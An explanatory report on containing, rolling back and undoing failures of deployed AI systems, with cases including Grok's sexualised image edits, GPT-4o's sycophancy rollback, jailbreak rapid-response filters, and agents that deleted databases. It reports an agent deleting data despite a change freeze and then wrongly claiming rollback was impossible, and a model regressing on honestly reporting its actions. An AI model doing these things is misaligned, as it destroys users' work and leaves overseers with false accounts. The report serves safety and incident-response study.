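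The company now caps every account at 25 emails an hour and stops accepting new customers. This cuts the fraudulent invoices to 1,000 an hour. The cap also delays legitimate email from the 600 businesses that normally send more than 25 an hour, including a courier firm whose customers won't hear about their parcels until the evening.

At noon, staff switch on a filter that holds back any email containing bank details. It catches 95% of the remaining fake invoices, which leaves about 50 an hour, but it also stops most real ones. At 3 p.m. the company lifts the filter for businesses whose identity staff have checked and bars everyone else from using the assistant for billing. Large customers are sending invoices again by the evening, but a plumber who signed up last week may have to wait until Monday.

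Shutting the assistant down would stop the last 50 fake invoices an hour, but it would also cut off all 50,000 businesses that use it, including clinics that use it to tell patients about changed appointments. The company decides against a shutdown, which is defensible at 50 fake invoices an hour but would have been much less so at 20,000.

This sequence suits misuse by a limited number of people. If the assistant itself had started changing the bank details in genuine invoices, blocking accounts would have done little, because any customer could have been affected. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind, in which an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential customers. Those customers still get answers unrelated to their requests about 15% of the time, because the fault is in the model, and staff eventually shut the model down for them too.

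### What companies have committed to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers as they stood in December 2025. All twelve include safeguards against the misuse of dangerous capabilities in deployed models. Nine set conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight for halting development.

These halting conditions are mostly about release and apply when a model turns out to have a dangerous capability before the developer has suitable safeguards in place. They would do little to help staff who discover fake invoices choose between a cap and a filter. Most of the policies also focus on a few extreme threats, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, rather than ordinary fraud.

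Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, non-binding guidance for other organisations, divides the response into three stages. In the first hour, staff block inputs known to cause harm, switch on filters or restrict access. In the first 24 hours, they extend those measures to related variants of the problem. Over the following days or weeks, they fix the source. Microsoft recommends having at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause.

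Like the reporting deadlines, this target does not count the time before a failure is detected. It is still useful to test in a drill, because an organisation that has to write its first filter during the emergency will probably miss the target.

Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a fault appears in one answer in a hundred, staff need about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

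### Automatic and manual triggers

Stock markets have long used automatic containment. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall closes them until the next day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. Nobody had to decide during the panic whether to stop trading, and it resumed automatically after each pause.

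China's stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers in January 2016, with thresholds of 5% and 7%. On January 7 the market hit both within half an hour of opening, which ended trading for the day. Many observers thought the breakers had made the fall steeper, because investors rushed to sell before the next pause. Regulators suspended them after four trading days.

An AI company has a harder problem than a stock exchange because it usually has to estimate a rise in harmful answers from an imperfect monitor, whereas an exchange can read its index directly. A 15-minute trading pause may also calm investors, but pausing a faulty model doesn't fix it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend automatic triggers mainly where people would be too slow, such as blocking a dangerous output before it reaches the user. People also need to be able to trigger restrictions, for failures that no threshold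 covers. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

How readily a company should trigger a restriction depends on what the restriction costs. If it costs C and prevents harm H when the alarm is real, it is worth imposing when

chance that the alarm is real > C ÷ H

An alarm that is usually false can justify a small restriction but not a large one. Suppose pausing a whole service costs $20,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm. The pause is worthwhile if at least one alarm in 50 is real. The hypothetical monitor in the discussion of false alarms was right only about once in 1,100 alarms, so pausing the service each time would cost more than it saved. But if the suspected harm comes from one account, and suspending that account for ten minutes would prevent the same harm for $50, the suspension is worthwhile even if only one alarm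 in 20,000 is real. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, though they don't do this arithmetic.

The formula leaves out some of the harm false triggers cause. Staff who have seen hundreds of pointless pauses may start ignoring alarms or disable the trigger. Outsiders may also set it off deliberately. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, the model shuts down for most customers when users mark more than 3% of its answers as unsatisfactory. A few thousand people with a grievance could probably reach that threshold in an afternoon.

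### Fallbacks for people who depend on the system

A restriction does less damage if customers have something else to use. Engineers call it graceful degradation when a system loses function in planned steps instead of all at once. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and customers with safety-critical uses agree on a fallback beforehand, such as continued access for approved customers, an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator.

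An earlier or weaker model is often the quickest replacement to put in place, but it may have the same flaw, especially if it shares training data with its successor. People are less likely to share the flaw, but there are seldom enough of them. Suppose an AI system answers 6,000 calls a day for a hospital, at five minutes each. That is 500 hours of work, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. If the hospital has ten people who can take over, they can handle 960 calls, or 16%. The hospital has to decide in advance which calls those will be and what the other callers will hear. A recording that gives the emergency number and asks people with routine questions to call back tomorrow is much better than no answer. The ten people also need regular practice, or they may no longer know how to do the job when the system fails.

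A developer that has promised customers a minimum uptime has a reason to restore a dangerous model early, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts include exceptions for such cases. They also worry that shutdowns will become harder as more products depend on each model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many customers relied on either. For some uses, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, O'Brien and colleagues think limiting AI's involvement may be safer than relying on any fallback.

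### When stopping is unsafe

A safe state is a condition in which a system can be left without causing further harm. For many chatbots, being switched off is a safe state. A safe state is harder to identify for a moving vehicle, and engineers have argued about it for years. They use the term "minimal risk condition", which usually means a stable stop that a car reaches when its software can't continue safely. But *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings may end up somewhere dangerous. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, but moving the car to the shoulder carries its own risk.

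The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, is the best-documented case of a recovery manoeuvre that made an injury worse. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next nine seconds from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then moved off again a twentieth of a second later with her underneath.

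The software classified the collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the trapped woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, and might have continued for as much as 100 feet. It stopped early because its software detected a slipping wheel, but the software never detected that a person was trapped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but by then the car was already moving.

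Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it blocks the road. He thinks public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise's designers towards clearing the road quickly. Cruise's remedy was a software update. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, states that with the update the car would have stayed where it was.

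The filing covered 950 units with the same collision software. Cruise kept its driverless fleet running after the crash, which its chief executive called an "extremely rare event". California suspended the company's permits on October 24, and Cruise paused all its driverless cars two days later. Other cars had therefore kept driving with the flaw for more than three weeks. Pausing the fleet on the first night would have contained the flaw while engineers looked for the cause.

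On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stayed still when they needed to move. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

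San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis during the December power outage, though this is probably the number of stoppages, not individual cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Waymo operated hundreds of cars in the city (Fortune, 2025), so many of them must have stopped more than once. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

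A queue like this grows quickly. If remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, 120 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the last of them will wait twelve minutes. One car that stops to ask for help is reasonably safe, but a few hundred stopping at once can block a city, even if each car's software is working as its designers intended. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It has since added a way to tell the whole fleet about an outage, so that cars can cross junctions without asking for help when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders can't judge how large a surge it could handle now.

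Other stoppages have had similar effects on a smaller scale. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of them, including one about a driverless car that obstructed an ambulance near a fatal shooting in Austin. The paper concludes that cars need to follow instructions from police and others with authority at the scene. These reports, too, cover only cases that went wrong.

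The safe state for an AI agent halted partway through a task depends on the task, and often nobody has worked it out beforehand. Suppose an agent is moving 800 employees to a new payroll system. For each person, it creates a new record, checks it and deletes the old one. If someone halts the agent between the first step and the last, that employee has two records and may be paid twice. Halting it between employees avoids this, but if it has moved 400 people and payday is tomorrow, the old system will pay only the other 400. Someone then has to run both systems or postpone the payment, and the agent's operator may not know that payday is tomorrow.

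Databases avoid part of the problem of half-finished work by grouping steps into transactions, which either finish completely or have no effect. An agent that works across the systems of a bank, an airline and an employer usually can't group its steps this way. The operator can let the agent finish its current step, which makes sense before a planned outage. This is much riskier if the agent may be acting outside its limits, because it would finish the step using the same judgement that caused the alarm. Similarly, the Cruise car misjudged what kind of accident it had been in and followed the wrong procedure.

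A reasonable default is to block the agent from taking new actions, preserve the logs and alert someone who understands the task. The operator also has to stop any scheduled jobs and other agents that the agent started, since they can keep running without it. People can then decide what to repair.

### Grok's image editing, January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, against about 312,000 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample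 of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

The failure was easy to detect. The images were public, and on December 28 Grok's own account posted an apology for sexualised pictures of two young girls. The first general restriction came eleven or twelve days later. Conger and colleagues date it to January 8, while Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported it on January 9. X announced further restrictions on January 14, in a statement that DW quoted.

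| Date | Restriction | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 or 9 | Only paying users could generate or edit images with Grok on X | Paying users could continue, and the separate Grok app remained free |
| January 14 | Nobody could use Grok's X account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing | The app and website, and pictures of women in leotards or one-piece swimsuits |
| January 14 | Nobody could use Grok on X to generate pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis where this is illegal | The app and website, and countries where it is legal |

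In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, X first limited users and then limited a capability. Conger and colleagues reported that the first step significantly reduced the number of images. Anyone willing to pay could still use the capability, however. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to nearly all of them.

AI Forensics, a European research group, found that about half of Grok's images on X between December 25 and January 1 depicted people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%. Most of this drop can't be credited to the restrictions X announced on January 14, because it had already happened by then. X may have introduced some filters before announcing them, or paying users may have asked for different pictures. Because the figures are shares, they don't give the number of such images that remained.

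The restrictions had much less effect on what the chatbot produced outside public posts. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a Reuters test in which nine reporters submitted photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to sexualise the pictures, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, though with so few requests the difference could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request of this kind.

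Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported on a WIRED investigation in which researchers said newer filters appeared to have reduced the digital undressing of real people. Explicit deepfakes were still online. xAI's safety policy probably would not have prompted a faster response, since the threats it covers, as listed by METR, are loss of control and malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks. But AI Forensics notes that xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and argues that this committed the company to identifying risks from nonconsensual sexual images.

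### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give answers its developer meant it to refuse. Developers can try to make a model resist every jailbreak, or they can accept that some will work and try to block each new kind soon after it appears. Peng and colleagues tested the second approach in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took a few examples of an attack, in some tests only one, and had a language model write many variations. Then they retrained a filter on the variations and measured how many further attacks succeeded.

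In "Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples", the best filter, trained on one example of each attack strategy, reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15. If an attack had worked 24% of the time, a 240-fold reduction would bring that down to 0.1%, and a 15-fold reduction to 1.6%. The difference matters because attackers change jailbreaks that stop working. The models and attacks tested are now two years old, so the exact factors may not hold today.

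Developers have since adopted the idea. In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it described generating artificial jailbreaks similar to those it had discovered and training new filters on them. The second stage of Microsoft's guidance similarly extends the first hour's blocks to related variants. Microsoft treats simple lists of blocked inputs as a temporary measure because a small change in wording can get past them.

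A retrained filter can also block harmless requests, so staff need to test it on ordinary conversations before they switch it on. The method can't begin until someone has seen the jailbreak, so it speeds up the response but not the detection.

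## Rolling a model back to an earlier version

A rollback replaces the current version of a model or its configuration with an earlier one. This is attractive in an emergency because staff don't have to understand the failure first. If a chatbot starts giving bad answers after an update, they can restore the previous version and look for the cause afterwards.

### The steps of a rollback

Preparation for a rollback starts before the release, because the operator has to keep the old version ready to serve. Storing its weights is not enough, since a server running the new version has to load the old one before it can answer with it. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers and has 50 spares loaded with the old version. Staff move 5% of the traffic to the spares, load the old version onto the 50 servers this frees, and repeat. If each round takes 30 minutes, the last users get the old version after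 nine and a half hours. With 1,000 spares the switch could be almost immediate, but the hardware would cost twice as much.

Companies usually keep old versions in service for only a limited time. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in November 2026 when it would retire GPT-5.6, while GPT-6.2 was still rolling out. A company can keep a retired model's weights, but it will need longer to return to that model than to one still in service.

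When a failure occurs, staff have to identify the last good version, which may not be the previous one. In 2025 Anthropic rolled back the change that triggered its compiler bug one model at a time. It rolled back Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12, after user complaints suggested that Opus 3 had the same bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too, as a precaution. That is sensible when the old version is safe, because an unnecessary rollback then does little harm.

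Staff then shift traffic to the old version in steps, watching for overload. If routing is "sticky", as Anthropic's was, a user's follow-up messages usually go to the same server as the first, so people in long conversations may be the last to leave the flawed version unless staff move them.

After the switch, staff check the restored version for the original fault and for new ones. They also hold back the change that caused the failure so that the next scheduled release doesn't include it. This is harder when one release combines several changes, because any one of them, or several together, could be at fault. Three changes give seven possible combinations, and six give 63.

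### Choosing what to revert

The parts of a deployed system differ in how quickly staff can revert them and how many people the reversal affects.

| Part | Typical speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Everyone using the product that has the prompt |
| Filter | Minutes to hours | Every product behind the filter |
| Routing rule | Minutes on one platform, but sometimes weeks across several | Only the requests that the rule redirects |
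| Weights | Hours to days | Every product that uses that version |

A prompt doesn't necessarily apply to everyone who uses a model. Anthropic's April 2026 instruction to keep answers short, for example, never applied to customers who used the same models through its API, the company's direct connection for developers.

Reverting a filter is quick but can remove protection. If a retrained filter blocks too many harmless requests, going back to the old one lets those requests through again, but it also lets through the jailbreak that the new filter was stopping.

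Changing a routing rule can affect many users even though no weights change. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending some questions from free users to a more powerful model, as a product decision rather than a response to a safety failure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. Routing fixes can also take time to reach everyone. Anthropic began deploying its 2025 fix on September 4 and finished on its own platforms and Google's cloud by September 16. The rollout on Amazon's cloud was still under way when Anthropic published its account.

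### GPT-4o, April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a model's weights followed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people or agreed with them at the expense of honesty. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected user reports, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication.

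OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

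The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

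Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions. These covered personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The measures included thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. Users liked the update, but OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a test that counted them was bound to favour it. The test was also poorly suited to finding answers that please users at first but harm them later, and a small release gives little protection if staff don't measure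 the relevant harm.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. However, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning but gave more weight to the favourable numbers, a decision it later called wrong.

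OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before acting, according to Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's promise and spared it a possible rollback.

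### Finding a good earlier version

The reassurance that "we can always roll back" depends on four assumptions:

- A good earlier version exists.
- That version still fits the software around it.
- Returning to it does not bring back flaws that staff have already fixed.
- The harm stops when the faulty version does.

The GPT-4o case does poorly on the first of these, though it is usually described as a success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

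The rollback removed the worst version but left a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. They don't sort the cases by model version, so it's unclear how many might have been prevented by rolling back sooner or to an older version. A rollback can only reduce a flaw that every available version shares, and experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take larger changes to how developers train models.

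### Old software in new surroundings

An earlier version may have worked well only because of software that has since changed. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, discovered this on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the events.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to install the new code on one server. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth.

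By then Power Peg was defective. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and had not retested Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders long after it had filled the original orders.

Staff couldn't locate the fault, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Flagged orders were still coming in, so these servers began running Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and lost over $460 million. The SEC found that removing the code worsened the problem, though it gave no figure for the additional loss.

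Knight's rollback failed because staff restored the servers' old code while incoming orders still carried a flag whose meaning had changed. Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the orders even though nobody understood the fault. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Containment, if available, should usually come before an untested rollback.

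AI products have similar dependencies. Anthropic adjusts the prompts and other software in Claude Code before each model release because each model behaves a little differently. It released the short-answer instruction with Claude Opus 4.7, which is wordier than Opus 4.6, but the instruction lowered both models' test scores equally. Going back to Opus 4.6 without removing the instruction would not have reversed the drop. Anthropic now applies changes meant for one model only to that model.

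Restoring the weights, prompt, filters and tool settings that worked together is safer than restoring only some of them. But even that combination can be out of date. If an airline changed its booking system last week, an agent with last month's tool settings may be unable to book a flight.

### Flaws that come back

Rolling a model back also undoes any repairs made to it since the earlier version. Suppose a company releases a model in May and discovers a jailbreak that produces 20 harmful answers a day. The June version resists the jailbreak but has a new fault that produces 100 harmful answers a day. Returning to the May version is worthwhile because it cuts the total from 100 to 20, but staff who check only for the new fault will wrongly conclude that the harm has stopped. If the company had blocked the jailbreak with a separate filter instead of retraining the model, it could have kept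 that protection through the rollback.

Anthropic's compiler bug shows how hard it can be to keep track of old repairs. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect answers. Going back to the old code would only hide that bug again, so Anthropic also replaced the faulty method of choosing words. A list of past repairs and the reasons for them helps staff see what they are about to undo.

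### Harm that continues after the reversal

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update and reversed it 78 minutes later, but the damage lasted for days. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the reversal at 05:27. The update was a settings file for software that watches Windows computers for attacks. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program had let bad data through, and the data made the computers crash.

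Computers that connected after 05:27 were safe, but many that had already received the file kept crashing. According to CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), machines that could not stay online to receive the corrected file needed a manual repair. Somebody had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file. GeekWire reported Microsoft's estimate that the update had affected 8.5 million devices. If half of them needed ten minutes of manual work each, the repairs would have taken about 700,000 hours.

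CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows machines running its software were back online by July 29, ten days after the reversal. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not offer that choice for settings files like this one. Four earlier files of the same type had worked, which gave staff confidence in the fifth. Afterwards the company planned to release such files gradually and to test rollbacks as well as updates.

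When a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, the developer can replace the model without updating anyone's computer. When a model runs on phones, in cars or on customers' own servers, the developer has to get the earlier version onto those machines. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an earlier version but cannot make anyone install it.

### What survives a rollback

A rollback doesn't change what the faulty version has already written. In a conversation that is still open, the restored model reads the earlier answers along with the user's next message. If those answers praised a reckless business plan, the restored model continues a conversation in which the plan already seems settled.

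Stored memory can carry the same influence into new conversations. Suppose the faulty version saved a note that a user is a gifted investor who should trust her instincts. A month later, a sound model may treat that note as an ordinary fact about her. OpenAI reported that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. That finding concerns memory in general, and OpenAI gave no figures for notes left behind by the April update. If a developer records which model version wrote each note, staff can later find the faulty version's notes and review or delete them. Restoring files that an agent has changed takes more work.

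A rollback also leaves customers' prompts unchanged. If a company has told a flattering model to be harsh when reviewing job applications, its reviews may become unfairly negative once the developer restores a more balanced model. Customers may need to adjust their prompts or settings even when a repair is correct. After replacing Claude's faulty method of choosing words, Anthropic said that some users might benefit from retuning a setting that controls how varied its answers are. Customers can't make these adjustments if they don't know that the model has changed. OpenAI didn't announce its April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it has since promised to announce even small updates.

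After a rollback, users may still believe what the faulty version told them. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed people, after its rollback, that they had received answers from the faulty version.

Text from a flawed version can also enter the training data of later models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's release, but the rise didn't look alarming because the word had been rare.

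Months later, OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all other responses. The reward signal for the personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt.

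OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. Its training data included many examples with the words "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI describes a loop in which models produce text with a verbal habit, developers train the next model on some of that text, and the habit becomes stronger.

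This is good evidence that removing a feature doesn't remove its effects from later models. It is weaker evidence of how much reused text spread the habit, because the rewards had already spread it beyond the Nerdy personality and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the two causes.

OpenAI removed the reward signal, filtered creature words out of its training data and gave GPT-5.5 a temporary instruction in its programming tool, Codex. It could find many of the affected examples by searching for particular words, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. Flattery can't be found by searching for a particular word, so to keep text from the April version of GPT-4o out of later training, a developer would need to know which version wrote each piece of text, or have a model judge millions of answers. Recording the version when the text is produced takes much less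 work, but it doesn't help with copies that users have already posted on the web.

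## Undoing what an AI agent has done

Rolling back a model does not undo what an agent has already done through its tools. Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders 9,000 chairs instead of 90, and staff restore last month's model the next morning. The supplier still has the order and may already be loading the chairs, so someone has to call and cancel it.

Reversing AI agents' actions is already common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue because of agent failures.

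### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if somebody can undo it completely. If an agent rewrites a clause in a draft contract incorrectly and the software has kept the previous version, restoring that version removes the mistake.

A payment is usually compensable, meaning that a refund can offset it but not erase it. Engineers call the refund a compensating action. It returns the money, but not any overdraft fee the payer's bank charged in the meantime.

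Leaking a secret is irreversible. If an agent posts a password on a public page, deleting the page doesn't erase the copies people have already made. The company can change the password so that the old one stops working, but it can't take back what people read while the old one still worked. Some secrets, such as a medical diagnosis, can't be changed at all.

Whether an action can be undone depends on preparation and timing as well as on the kind of action. A file edit is irreversible if nobody kept the old version. An email is reversible while the software holds it in the outbox, but Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that a recipient who has read it can't unread it. Vanlightly lists safeguards that have to exist before the mistake, such as a log that records each operation before it runs, stored versions that nobody can overwrite, and read-only backups.

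| Action | Class | Before the action | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Reversible | Save a copy | Restore the copy |
| Paying an invoice | Compensable | Hold the payment for an hour, or ask a person to approve large ones | Request a refund |
| Sending a password outside the company | Irreversible | Keep the password out of the agent's reach | Replace the password and check who used it |

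### What a runtime can do beforehand

An agent's runtime is the software that passes the agent's requests to its tools and returns the results. Because every action goes through the runtime, it can handle each class of action differently. Before a reversible action, it can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the files or of the whole environment. It can delay a compensable action, and for an irreversible one it can ask a person first or withhold permission.

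*GoEX* (Patil et al., 2024) made an early case for this design. It argues that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to judge the model's proposed code beforehand. A runtime should therefore let the user undo an action that turns out badly, and should limit the damage an agent's actions can do.

Sorting actions this way saves a lot of human attention. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, approving them all takes almost seven hours. If only 12 are irreversible, approving those takes 12 minutes, and the person is more likely to read them properly. But this depends on the runtime sorting actions correctly. An agent with command-line access can use the same tool to list a folder or erase a disk, so the runtime has to examine each command instead of relying on the tool's name.

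Limiting permissions helps even when the sorting is wrong, because the agent can't carry out actions it has no access to. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a partly trusted human delegate, whose authority an employer would limit from the start. The paper reviews 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, and finds the research fairly mature on attacks but weak on how to revoke an agent's permissions.

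### Three deleted databases

The best-known case of an agent destroying data happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds and runs software for users. Jason Lemkin was using it to make an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database after nine days of work. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran the destructive commands after some of its queries returned no results. Lemkin hadn't realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data.

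The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on July 18, in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually, which probably means he ran the rollback himself. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but doesn't say how many records were restored.

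The deletion had been reversible all along, and the greatest remaining danger was that Lemkin would believe the agent when it said otherwise. SaaStr attributes the false answer partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. After a failure, people should find out what backups exist from the provider or its documentation, not from the agent that caused the failure.

Replit has since separated test databases from live ones and given its agent access to the documentation. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can restore a test database to a checkpoint and a live one to any moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on what they pay. Replit warns elsewhere that rolling back the app leaves the database unchanged by default. A user who overlooks this may end up running old code on current data.

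In two cases from 2026, the customer's own backups disappeared along with the database. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, describes one case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of existing servers. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates, then copied the old file over. The agent started using that file and ran a command that deletes everything listed in it, including the real course platform.

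The command destroyed two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards, along with the automatic backups. Grigorev had seen the agent propose the command and let it run because the explanation sounded logical. Human approval is a weak safeguard when the person approving doesn't know what a command will affect. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

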